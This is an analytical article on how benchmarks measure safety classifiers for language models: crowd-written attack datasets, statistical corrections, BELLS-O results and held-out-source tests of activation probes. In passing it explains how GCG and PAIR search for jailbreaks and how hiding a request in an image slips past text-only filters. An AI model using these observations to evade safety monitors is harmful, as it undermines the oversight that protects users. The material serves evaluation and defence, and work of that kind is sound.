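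Other numbers in the paper are inconsistent too. Ahmed and colleagues say they selected from 160,583 harmful Anthropic prompts, four times as many as there are attacks in the release. Perhaps they counted single messages, or mixed in other Anthropic data. In either case, some of the "harmful" prompts may be harmless. They also report a precision of 95.2%, which implies false alarms on about 6% of the 2,000 harmless test prompts. But they say that none of those prompts scored above 0.027, and the threshold was 0.25, so there should have been no false alarms. The 95.9% is weak evidence about how well the classifier handles attacks from crowd workers or anyone else.

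Researchers also use the collection to test chat models, with a classifier as the judge. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page from a Stanford lab, describes a 995-item version from the HELM Safety benchmark and marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer measures differences between good models. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier adds anything to a current model will learn little from requests the model already declines.

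### How much 31,000 attacks from 50 people can show

The ordinary margin of error for a detection rate assumes that the attacks are independent. Attacks by the same worker usually aren't. If a classifier misses one attack built from a template, it will probably miss others built from the same template. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

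effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of attacks and m is the number per worker. The within-worker correlation ρ measures how much more similar the classifier's results are for two attacks by the same worker than for two by different workers. It is 0 if authorship makes no difference and 1 if the classifier catches either all or none of each worker's attacks.

About 80% of Anthropic's collection, or 31,000 attacks, came from about 50 workers, an average of 620 each. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 619 × 0.05, or about 32. For estimating a detection rate, the 31,000 attacks are then about as informative as 31,000 / 32, or roughly 970, independent ones. If the classifier catches 95% of them, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.24 if all 31,000 were independent.

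The value of 0.05 for ρ is an assumption. The effective number would be about 4,300 if ρ were 0.01, and about 250 if it were 0.2. The true value also differs between classifiers, since one may miss a worker's favourite trick that another catches. Evaluators can estimate ρ for their own classifier, because the release identifies each attack's author. The formula also assumes that all 50 workers wrote the same number of attacks. If they didn't, the effective number would be lower.

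Collecting more attacks from the same workers adds little to the effective size. As m grows, the effective size approaches the number of workers divided by ρ, here 50 / 0.05 = 1,000, so even a million attacks from these 50 workers would count as no more than 1,000 independent ones. Attacks from new workers add much more. The other 270 or so workers wrote only about 7,800 attacks, but at the same ρ these would count as more than 3,000 independent ones. An evaluator could make better use of the collection by capping the number of attacks taken from each worker.

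A perfect score needs the same correction. The 3/n upper bound on the miss rate described earlier (the rule of three) is below 0.01% with n = 31,000, but about 0.3% with n = 970.

These two bounds apply to different populations. The 0.01% bound applies to further attacks by the same 50 people, and only if each attack is a new idea, which template attacks are not. The 0.3% bound applies to attacks by other workers Anthropic could have recruited in the same way, with the same instructions and pay, to attack the same models. If ρ were 1, the effective sample would be 50, and a classifier that caught every attack in the dataset could still have a true miss rate of 6%. Whatever the value of ρ, neither bound applies to fraudsters, extremists or curious teenagers, because they had no chance of being in the sample.

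A classifier can also learn the habits of the workers whose attacks it trains on. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for this effect in three crowd-written datasets that test language understanding. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and a single person wrote 24% of the questions used. A language model trained to recognise authors from the text alone picked out that person's questions with an F1 of 0.8.

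The researchers then compared a random split with one that tested the model on people whose questions it had never seen in training. On OpenBookQA, average accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for each of five groups of unfamiliar authors. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in about half the cases. To check whether the unfamiliar authors simply wrote harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved a small share of one prolific author's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that author's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so unfamiliarity must have been part of the problem. Accuracy barely changed in the third, MNLI, which is far larger and less dominated by a few people.

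None of these datasets contains attacks, so the effect on safety classifiers could be larger or smaller. But a few workers wrote a large share of Anthropic's collection, and a random split puts attacks by the 50 most prolific workers in both the training and the test half. Geva and colleagues recommend that no author appear in both halves, and the worker identifiers in Anthropic's release make such a split possible. If a classifier scored much lower on workers it hadn't been trained on, its score on the random split would partly reflect familiarity with those 50 people.

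### Steering workers towards even coverage

A researcher can assign topics to workers instead of letting them choose. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this at Google, using a program that assembled instructions from up to five parts. The instructions told the worker which safety rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate, and to choose a topic in advance. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way, averaging about 16 turns. Google paid workers for their time, so they gained nothing by rushing.

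The method let the researchers control the content. Attacks spread fairly evenly across the chosen combinations of race and gender, except for a few groups for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. But the designers now made choices that workers had made before. When Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from several sources into 20 clusters by meaning, about 42% of the conversations from their own study fell into two clusters, one on racism and one on race and gender bias, the subjects they had concentrated on.

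Google also sampled real conversations that users had flagged because a company chatbot had behaved badly, which allows a rare comparison with ordinary use. About 30% of these fell into a cluster of requests for advice and recommendations, and 13% into one on software and image analysis. Of the 3,767 Anthropic conversations in the comparison, only 20 fell into the advice cluster and one into the software cluster. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the Anthropic sample but 0.4% of the flagged conversations.

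Many of the flagged conversations probably came from ordinary users annoyed by a bad answer, so the set is not a sample of real attacks. Weidinger and colleagues note that the clusters may also partly reflect the different models' writing styles. Still, none of the red-teaming collections fully overlapped with the flagged conversations. Neither giving workers freedom nor assigning them topics produced the breadth of those conversations.

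Careful recruitment didn't produce consensus on labels either. For hate speech and stereotypes, Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted group judge the replies, and had people outside the group judge some of the conversations for comparison. Members said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders said so in 41%. Agreement across all annotators, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.50. A test set's labels therefore depend on who labels it as well as on who writes the attacks.

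### Forums, games and contests

Some builders of attack datasets collect what people have already written instead of recruiting workers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse attack datasets. One had gathered posts from an online community where members discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot, and another studied real conversations with a language model. These writers had their own reasons for attacking, which brings the sample closer to real use. But forum users probably post successes more often than failures. They also copy one another, so a popular jailbreak can appear many times with small changes, which causes the same clustering as when one worker writes many prompts. Some collections record the date of each prompt, so researchers can study change over time.

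Games attract volunteers by making the attack fun. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of classifiers and other guardrails, includes prompts from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The players are numerous and inventive, but they all have this one goal, so their prompts are a good sample of ways to extract a secret and contain little about topics such as harassment.

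Contests are similarly biased towards whatever the organisers reward. In Google's comparison, conversations from a public red-teaming event at the hacker convention DEF CON clustered around account passwords, personal data and mathematics, topics that were much rarer in the Anthropic sample. Unlike pay per conversation, prizes for success don't reward people for repeating a template that fails, but they also encourage people to stop exploring once they find a method that works.

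Other datasets use a language model to write some of the attacks. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced AttaQ, a set of English questions, some written this way and some taken from Anthropic's crowd workers. The model refused to write questions about certain crimes, which left gaps in the set. AttaQ's creators expect this problem to grow as models become safer and refuse more often.

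## What broad benchmarks of classifiers establish

Every attack dataset reflects the people who wrote it and the conditions they worked under. Benchmark builders try to reduce this bias by pooling many datasets, since one dataset's quirks matter less when it is a small part of the total. They collect public datasets, convert the labels to a common scheme, run every classifier on all the items and average the results.

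### Pooling existing datasets

GuardBench, which Bassani and Sanchez published in 2024, pools 40 datasets and includes tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish. Vendors quote its scores. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's top four classifiers scored 85% or 86% across the 40 datasets. Classifiers from NVIDIA and Meta, the only other companies in the top ten, scored between 76% and 82%.

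Converting the labels is difficult. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a classifier of that name, notes that datasets and classifiers often define harm categories in incompatible ways, so scores for a single category are not reliably comparable. A benchmark can avoid the problem by keeping only the verdict, harmful or harmless, but this hides which kinds of harm a classifier misses. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used a method that took more work to build GuardZoo, a pool of 32,460 items from nine sources. Several language models relabelled the items under one list of 15 categories, and people adjudicated.

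Evaluators also need a rule for weighting a pool's sources. Two of GuardZoo's nine sources supply half of its items, while the smallest supplies under 2%. If an evaluator counts errors over the whole pool, a classifier could get every item from the smallest source wrong and lose less than two points of accuracy. If the evaluator instead averages the nine sources' scores, each of the smallest source's 632 items counts about 15 times as much as an item from the largest.

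Pooling datasets helps more when their sources differ. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets on language model safety from June 2018 to December 2024. Of the 59 that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Forty datasets may therefore amount to far fewer than forty independent collections. Reuse also makes it harder to keep test items out of a classifier's training data, because the same request can appear in several datasets.

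The datasets share gaps as well. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 were only in English. About half consisted of items written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural conversations with a language model. Pooling datasets does not fill a gap that all of them share. Some datasets are also out of date. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 items from four datasets, one of which is RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of text snippets for a model to complete. Röttger and colleagues say that such data no longer reflects how people use chatbots.

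Most of the 144 datasets were meant for testing chat models, and a good test for a chat model may be too easy for a classifier. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that earlier datasets often use examples that state their harmful intent openly, and often lack subtle harmless examples. It also argues that GuardBench inherits the limitations of the datasets it pools.

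### Attacks tuned to one target model

GCG and PAIR are two methods that search for attacks on one target model. GCG adds a nonsensical string to a request and uses the target's internal calculations to adjust the string until the target complies. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, read the target's reply and try again.

These searches discard prompts that the target refused, although a classifier should flag many of those too. Waibl and colleagues argue that a classifier should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not it works on a given model. The remaining prompts reflect the target's weaknesses. Two teams that started from the same 100 requests but attacked different models would end up with different prompts, and the same classifier might catch 90% of one set and 70% of the other.

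BELLS-O leaves these attacks out. It includes typical nonsensical strings but does not rerun the search that produces them, so its results cannot show how a classifier would fare against someone who ran that search, let alone someone who searched against the classifier itself. Waibl and colleagues say that a proper test would need a range of target models instead of a fixed dataset.

### The 2025 result: generalists beat marketed classifiers

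BELLS-O follows an earlier benchmark called BELLS. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used it to compare five marketed classifiers with six generalist models, which they asked only to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, more than 4,000 jailbreak versions of harmful requests, and 330 benign prompts. They combined the results into one score:

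BELLS score = ¼ × detection on jailbreaks + ¼ × detection on direct requests + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate).

A classifier that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing. All six generalists finished above all five classifiers. GPT-4 led with 0.926, and the lowest generalist, Mistral Large, scored 0.825. The top classifier, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, too close to Mistral Large for their order to mean much. NeMo was also a generalist in a sense, since it was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt.

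The published results table appears to have its detection columns for direct requests and jailbreaks swapped. It lists LLM Guard, an open-source tool, as catching 79.9% of direct requests and 0.2% of jailbreaks. But the text describes LLM Guard as good at some jailbreaks, and a separate breakdown of direct requests shows it catching 0% or 3.3% in every harm category. For Lakera Guard, a commercial classifier, that breakdown averages 66.5%, the same figure as in the jailbreak column. With the columns exchanged, LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks and almost no direct requests, and Meta's Prompt Guard caught 54.5% of jailbreaks and 4.9% of direct requests. The swap does not affect the ranking, because the score weights the two rates equally.

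LLM Guard and Prompt Guard focus on jailbreaks, so their near-zero detection of direct requests reflects their purpose more than their quality. Mariaccia and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a real filter has to deal with every kind of misuse, which is a fair point for someone who plans to install only one. But including direct requests has a large effect on the ranking. If jailbreaks made up the whole detection half of the score, LLM Guard would rise from ninth place to fourth, with 0.90 against 0.93 for GPT-4. That score would overstate LLM Guard's performance, because it counts false alarms only on plainly worded benign prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues found that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were poor at telling harmful from benign requests when both kinds were in jailbreak form.

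### How BELLS-O tests 33 systems

BELLS-O covers 33 systems from 17 developers and evaluates them separately on each task. In the content moderation task, systems judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. The request set contains 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In most of the 11 harm categories, the researchers wrote 30 requests by hand, took 40 from public datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two researchers approved every item and left out borderline cases. A second set pairs requests with machine-written answers. The researchers checked all of the harmless answers and a sample of the harmful ones.

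For jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues applied their 13 techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, which produced 6,406 prompts. They also used three other sets, BET, WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild. BET layers several disguises but starts from only ten harmful requests and one harmless one. WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild are public collections, and In-the-Wild consists of jailbreaks that people had shared online. For prompt injection, they used two more public sets. They ran most specialised classifiers only on the task each was built for.

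Waibl and colleagues repeated the content moderation tests five times and found almost no variation between runs, so most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. Qwen3Guard, a specialised classifier, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests, with a 95% interval of 93.4% to 96.1%. The researchers ran the jailbreak and injection tests only once. Where many prompts shared a base request, they widened the intervals because such prompts, like attacks by one crowd worker, aren't independent. BET's 8,233 attacks count as only about 155 independent ones.

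Because every classifier sees the same prompts, the researchers could also compare two systems item by item. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which they disagree. If system A catches b harmful prompts that B misses, and B catches c that A misses, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Qwen3Guard caught 34 requests that PolyGuard-Qwen, another specialised classifier, missed, and missed 12 that PolyGuard-Qwen caught. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 500 times. Against Ministral 3B, a small generalist, the counts were 46 and 25, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 57 times. Because Waibl and colleagues were testing ten pairs, they accepted a difference only if chance would produce it no more than once in 200 times. By that standard, Qwen3Guard is better than PolyGuard-Qwen but not demonstrably better than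 Ministral, even though PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral caught the same share of requests, 92.9%.

### Which systems led on each task

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmful answers | Ministral 3B | Generalist | 96.1% | 6.9% |
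| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Prompt injections | gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 69.2% | 2.6% |

On content moderation, the top specialised and generalist systems caught between 93% and 96% of harmful requests, and no difference between a specialised leader and a generalist one was statistically significant. The typical specialised classifier was about five times faster. The two types were comparable only at the top, since Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% and Google's ShieldGemma 2B only 18.3%.

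Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of harmful requests in jailbreak form, the highest rate of any system. It also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in the same form, so it was reacting mostly to the form. The five specialised jailbreak detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the generalists.

Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of the plainly worded harmless requests in the content moderation set, far more than any other system, so the 81.9% does not mean that it would block four fifths of a company's ordinary messages. The 81.9% also depends on the labelling rule, under which a harmless question in a jailbreak template counts as benign. An operator who wants to stop anyone using jailbreak templates would consider many of these flags correct.

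The generalists' lead on jailbreaks has one exception, In-the-Wild, where the specialised detectors caught a median of 91.8% and the generalists about 73%. This weakens the case that generalists are better at stopping jailbreaks in practice, because In-the-Wild comes closest to what real users try. But the collection has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their detectors on it. It also has no verified harmless prompts, so there is no way to tell how much of that detection came from flagging anything that looked like a jailbreak.

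The specialised tools may lead on prompt injection partly because Waibl and colleagues asked the generalists whether a text was harmful, not whether it was an injection. One of the two test sets, from the company deepset, contains many injections with no harmful request. No generalist caught more than half of the attacks in that set, while PIGuard caught 85%. On the other set, GPT-5.2 caught 96% and PIGuard 99%. A generalist prompted to look for injections might do much better.

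The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy on content moderation. In a separate trial of three prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 74.5% of the requests correctly with the shortest prompt and 84.5% with either of the longer ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% with the shortest prompt to 86.1% with one of the longer ones. Waibl and colleagues used the shortest prompt for every model to keep conditions equal, and acknowledge that this understates what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do. A generalist's score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a buyer who changes the prompt needs to test the model again.

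### The fingerprint of the model that wrote the test

In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B caught about 97% of harmful requests and beat the other classifiers by a wide margin. The result was suspicious because Ministral 3B is small and cheap, and an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic requests. Waibl and colleagues suspected a fingerprint, a statistical regularity in a model's writing that a related model can detect. A Mistral model might then flag Mistral's harmful requests partly because of how they were written.

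To remove the fingerprint, they had the Mistral model paraphrase about 7,000 human-written texts, then trained a different model to turn the paraphrases back into something like the originals. After this model rewrote the 380 synthetic requests, Ministral's detection rate dropped to 94%. No other system's score changed much. If the rewriting had merely made the requests vaguer or harder, other systems should have scored lower too.

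A drop of three points overall means about 33 more misses. Since only the 380 synthetic requests changed, detection on those must have fallen by almost nine points. A developer who used one model to write an entire test set could see a larger distortion in the overall detection rate.

The evidence covers only one model, and both figures come from an earlier test setup. In the final results, Ministral catches 91.2% of the requests that people wrote or the researchers took from public datasets. Even if it caught every synthetic request, it would catch only 94.3% overall, so the fingerprint alone can't explain the original 97%. The drop after paraphrasing is better evidence than the starting figure.

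Waibl and colleagues also found that most systems did slightly better on the paraphrased synthetic requests than on the rest, by a median of 2.8 points. The Mistral family's advantage was between 1.2 and 4.9 points, so it no longer stood out.

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 77.4% of the synthetic requests but 57.8% of the others, a gap of 19.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 12.2 points. The researchers had used Haiku to pick the best candidates, though not to write them, before making the final selection by hand. They can't rule out that Haiku tended to pick requests that are easy for Claude models to catch. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which had no part in the selection, had a gap of 9.9 points, so some of the difference probably has another cause. But using a model to choose items it will be tested on carries a risk similar to having it write them.

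### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse requires the general abilities of a large language model. In a study a year later, which Mariaccia also worked on, specialised classifiers matched the best general-purpose models on content moderation. The results differ mostly because the two studies tested different products on different material.

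The 2025 ranking included no specialised classifier trained mainly for content moderation. The researchers tested one, Llama Guard 4, on direct requests, and it caught about 63%, less than any generalist. In BELLS-O it caught 70.4% and trailed most of the generalists. The specialised classifiers that now match the leaders, such as Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian, were not in the 2025 test, so the later BELLS-O result doesn't show that the products tested in 2025 have caught up.

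The two studies largely agree on jailbreaks. Both found that specialised tools respond to the form of known attacks and often miss harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. BELLS-O shows the drawback of relying on form more clearly because it counts false alarms on harmless requests in jailbreak form, which Mariaccia and colleagues measured but left out of their score. It also reports each task separately, so a tool that specialises in jailbreaks is not penalised for ignoring plain requests.

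A claim that one type of system is better than the other therefore needs to specify the task. Waibl and colleagues also found that newer or larger generalists mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless jailbreak prompts than GPT-5.2, but it also caught fewer of the harmful ones (86.4% compared with 90.5%).

### What buyers and developers can take from the scores

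Large differences on clearly described content are good evidence of which classifier is better, even without a perfect sample of real traffic. A classifier that detects 95% of harmful content is a better choice for general content moderation than one that detects 18%, when neither flags any of the harmless prompts. Some of the ordering also holds across benchmarks. IBM's classifiers beat NVIDIA's and Meta's on GuardBench, and its Granite Guardian beat theirs in BELLS-O, though the versions differed and the two benchmarks may share some source data.

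Small differences are much weaker evidence. Qwen3Guard's lead of about two points over PolyGuard-Qwen was significant when Waibl and colleagues compared the five leaders, but would not have been if they had corrected for comparing all 24 systems. They also used only 300 harmless prompts. A classifier that flags none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean up to 1,300 false alarms on a service with 100,000 harmless messages.

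Broad benchmarks are useful for finding gaps in what a classifier detects. Waibl and colleagues list 30 cases in which a system's detection rate for one harm category was at least 20 points below its overall rate. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 74.1% of harmful requests overall but 38% of those involving scams, disinformation and other manipulation. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% overall but 66.6% of those about self-harm. With about 100 requests per category, each category's rate is uncertain by roughly nine points, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance, but the two above are probably real. Among the jailbreak detectors, PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 7% of harmful questions placed among a series of harmless ones.

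Some gaps reflect what a product was designed for. In a single run, Microsoft's Azure text classifier caught 90% of hate speech and self-harm requests but only 7% of requests about hacking. This suggests the tool was never meant to cover hacking. A buyer who needs hacking covered would still need a different product.

A fixed test set is also useful for regression testing, which means rerunning the same test after an update to see whether anything got worse. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier. On harmful requests, 17 of 22 systems were within two points of their old detection rate. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because of an update by the vendor. GPT-5.2's detection rate had dropped by 4.3 points even though the researchers had requested the same version of the model, and they could not identify the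 cause.

Such comparisons are valid only if the test program stays the same. ThinkGuard, another specialised classifier, scored nine points higher in the second run only because the researchers had changed how their program interpreted its replies.

### Refusals that the protected model would have made anyway

BELLS-O tests specialised classifiers without a chatbot attached. Other evaluations test a classifier together with the model it protects and count how many attacks the pair refuses. Refusals that came from the model's own training can then be wrongly credited to the classifier.

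Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When a classifier blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed message and never queries the model, so each refusal has only one origin. An evaluator can count the fixed messages as blocks and the remaining refusals as the model's, using replies already on file. The classifier's share is then

share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals).

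They applied this to WildGuard, a classifier that reads only text, in front of two models that accept both text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests. The share depended almost entirely on which text reached the classifier:

| What WildGuard reads | Blocks | Model refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
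| The disguised request, as the attacker sends it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create the situation in either of the first two rows. The 99% can't occur in a deployed system, because an attacker who disguises a request does not also supply the plain version. It arises because benchmarks store the original request, and the evaluator's test program may pass that to the classifier instead of the disguised text. Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to a widely copied design in which one data field holds the prompt for every stage, and found the same gap in four other published test programs. Another defence's largest measured benefit was a 63-point cut in successful attacks. When the defence was given the text an attacker would really send, the cut was 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

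An ineffective classifier can look effective if the model behind it is cautious. When 100 requests were presented in images, a text-only classifier blocked none of them, but the model behind it refused 91. With a classifier that could read images, the system refused all 100, and the classifier blocked 99 of them. Reporting only total refusals would make the two classifiers look similar.

The share of prompts a classifier blocks doesn't measure how much safer it makes the system, because the model might have refused some of those prompts itself. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the model without the classifier. On a model that readily answered requests in images, 60% of the attacks succeeded with no classifier, 59% and 61% with two text-only classifiers, and 2% with the classifier that reads images.

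A classifier can add a lot of protection even when it is the same model as the one answering requests. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests that they would themselves classify as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large.

When BELLS-O uses commercial general-purpose models as classifiers, it similarly credits them with blocks made by their providers' own filters. Google's service blocked about 42 of the 100 requests about harm to minors before Gemini 2.5 Flash could return a verdict, and Waibl and colleagues counted those blocks as detections. They treated Anthropic's blocks the same way. Without those blocks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on jailbreak prompts would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%. The combined figure is the right one for a buyer who uses the same service, because the filter comes with the model,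 but it is misleading as a measure of how well the language model itself recognises harm.

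## Whether scores carry over to datasets left out of training

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on two datasets, one of harmless office emails and one of roleplay jailbreaks. The classifier could label every text correctly, including held-back texts from the same two datasets, by calling a text harmless if it has a "From:" line and an attack if it doesn't. But with that rule, it would flag a harmless request to act out a scene from a play and pass an email with a hidden instruction for an AI assistant.

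The same shortcut is available with any number of sources. If source s supplies a share q of all texts, and a share p of its texts are attacks, a classifier that recognises only the source can reach an accuracy of

sum over all sources of q × max(p, 1 − p).

A source with only attacks or only harmless texts has a maximum of 1, so it adds its full share to the accuracy, whatever the texts are about.

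### Dataset bias in earlier research

Computer vision researchers ran into this problem long before anyone built attack datasets. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) credits Torralba and Efros with a 2011 check that trains a model to name the dataset a picture came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, the model could only guess. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) credits them with another check, which trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another. Lower accuracy on the second dataset is a sign of bias.

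Datasets have become larger and more varied, but *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) found that modern networks can still easily tell which one an image came from, using differences that people may not notice. It is largely unclear what the networks pick up on, and some of it seems useful for other tasks. So a recognisable source is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a model has learned something useless. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that researchers have since used the same check on brain scans, licence plate photos and text.

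Research on shortcut learning studies models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model meant to compare two sentences could instead react to the word "cat".

### Fomin's held-out-source test

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, ran the held-out-source test on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails, code, tables and tool outputs. Two datasets came from the same kind of password game, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 sources. Six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless texts, and six contain both.

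The classifiers are linear probes, which read the internal state of a language model. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Fomin took the list for the last token of the user's message from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. It has 4,096 numbers. A logistic regression then turned them into a score between 0 and 1:

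score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Training sets only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged, so it takes minutes. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a plain-language account of the study, names Anthropic and Google among the companies that use such probes in practice.

Fomin held out each source in turn and trained a new classifier every time. With D₁ to D_K for the sources and M for a measure such as accuracy,

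result for source i = M(classifier trained on every source except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ).

Researchers who study whether models work in unfamiliar settings already used this procedure. Fomin's new step was to apply it to collections of attack datasets. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers and calculated a single overall AUC.

With five-fold cross-validation on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996. Six of the sources come with official test sets, and on those it was 0.997. In the held-out-source test it fell to 0.912. The chance that a random harmless text scores higher than a random attack had risen from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. Three other language models gave similar results:

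| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Llama scored lowest in cross-validation, by a tiny margin, but second highest on datasets left out of training, about seven points ahead of the nearest Qwen model. A developer choosing between these models by cross-validation would have learned almost nothing about which one would perform best on new data.

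For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin reports results from the layer with the highest held-out accuracy. Choosing a layer by its test results tends to inflate accuracy, so the real gaps may be slightly larger. A bigger language model did not help. In an incomplete run on Llama-3.3-70B, the held-out AUC was 0.910.

### Losses differ widely between sources

The overall gap conceals large differences. For the six sources with official test sets, Fomin compared accuracy on those sets with accuracy when the whole source was absent from training:

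| Source | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, held-out source | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different texts from each source, so the losses are approximate. The deepset test set has only 116 texts, so its first figure has a margin of error of about seven points, and there may have been no loss on that source. The four large losses are too big to explain this way. Zenity Labs suggests that a customer would probably buy the classifier after seeing the familiar-source column but not after seeing the held-out column.

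The type of attack does not reliably predict how well a classifier will do. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, yet the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Results on one language model also do not reliably predict results on another. The Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides injections in tool outputs, while the classifier built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

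Even the ranking of types of classifier was unstable in these results, which undercuts the benchmark builders' fallback position that scores would be lower on new data but the ranking would stay the same. On Llama, a probe that read the activations directly had 81.8% accuracy on held-out sources, compared with 74.5% for a probe that read a processed version of them. On Gemma the order reversed, with 68.3% for the direct probe and 76.2% for the probe on processed activations. A small neural network, which can learn more complicated rules than logistic regression, had a held-out AUC of only 0.841 on Llama.

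### How far recognising the source would go

The formula at the start of the section shows how easily a classifier could exploit the sources in this collection. Given the size and share of attacks that Fomin lists for each source, a classifier that recognised every text's source and ignored everything else would be right about 90% of the time. If it scored each text by its source's share of attacks, its AUC would be about 0.97, which is higher than the real classifier's AUC on held-out sources.

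The real classifier must nevertheless have learned to tell attacks from harmless texts within jayavibhav and qualifire, even if much of what it learned did not work elsewhere. Recognising the source alone would give an accuracy of about 50% on jayavibhav, where about half the texts are attacks, and 60% on qualifire. The classifier reached 94.5% on new texts from jayavibhav and 95.8% on qualifire.

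Fomin also argues that single-class sources do not cause the gap, since it is still 12.5 points of accuracy in five of the mixed sources. This evidence is limited because the classifiers still trained on 11 single-class sources and could have learned from those to rely on dataset style. A more direct test would leave all 11 out of training.

Fomin tested whether the activations reveal the source dataset by training another classifier to predict it, following Torralba and Efros. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% using sparse features, a different representation of them. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

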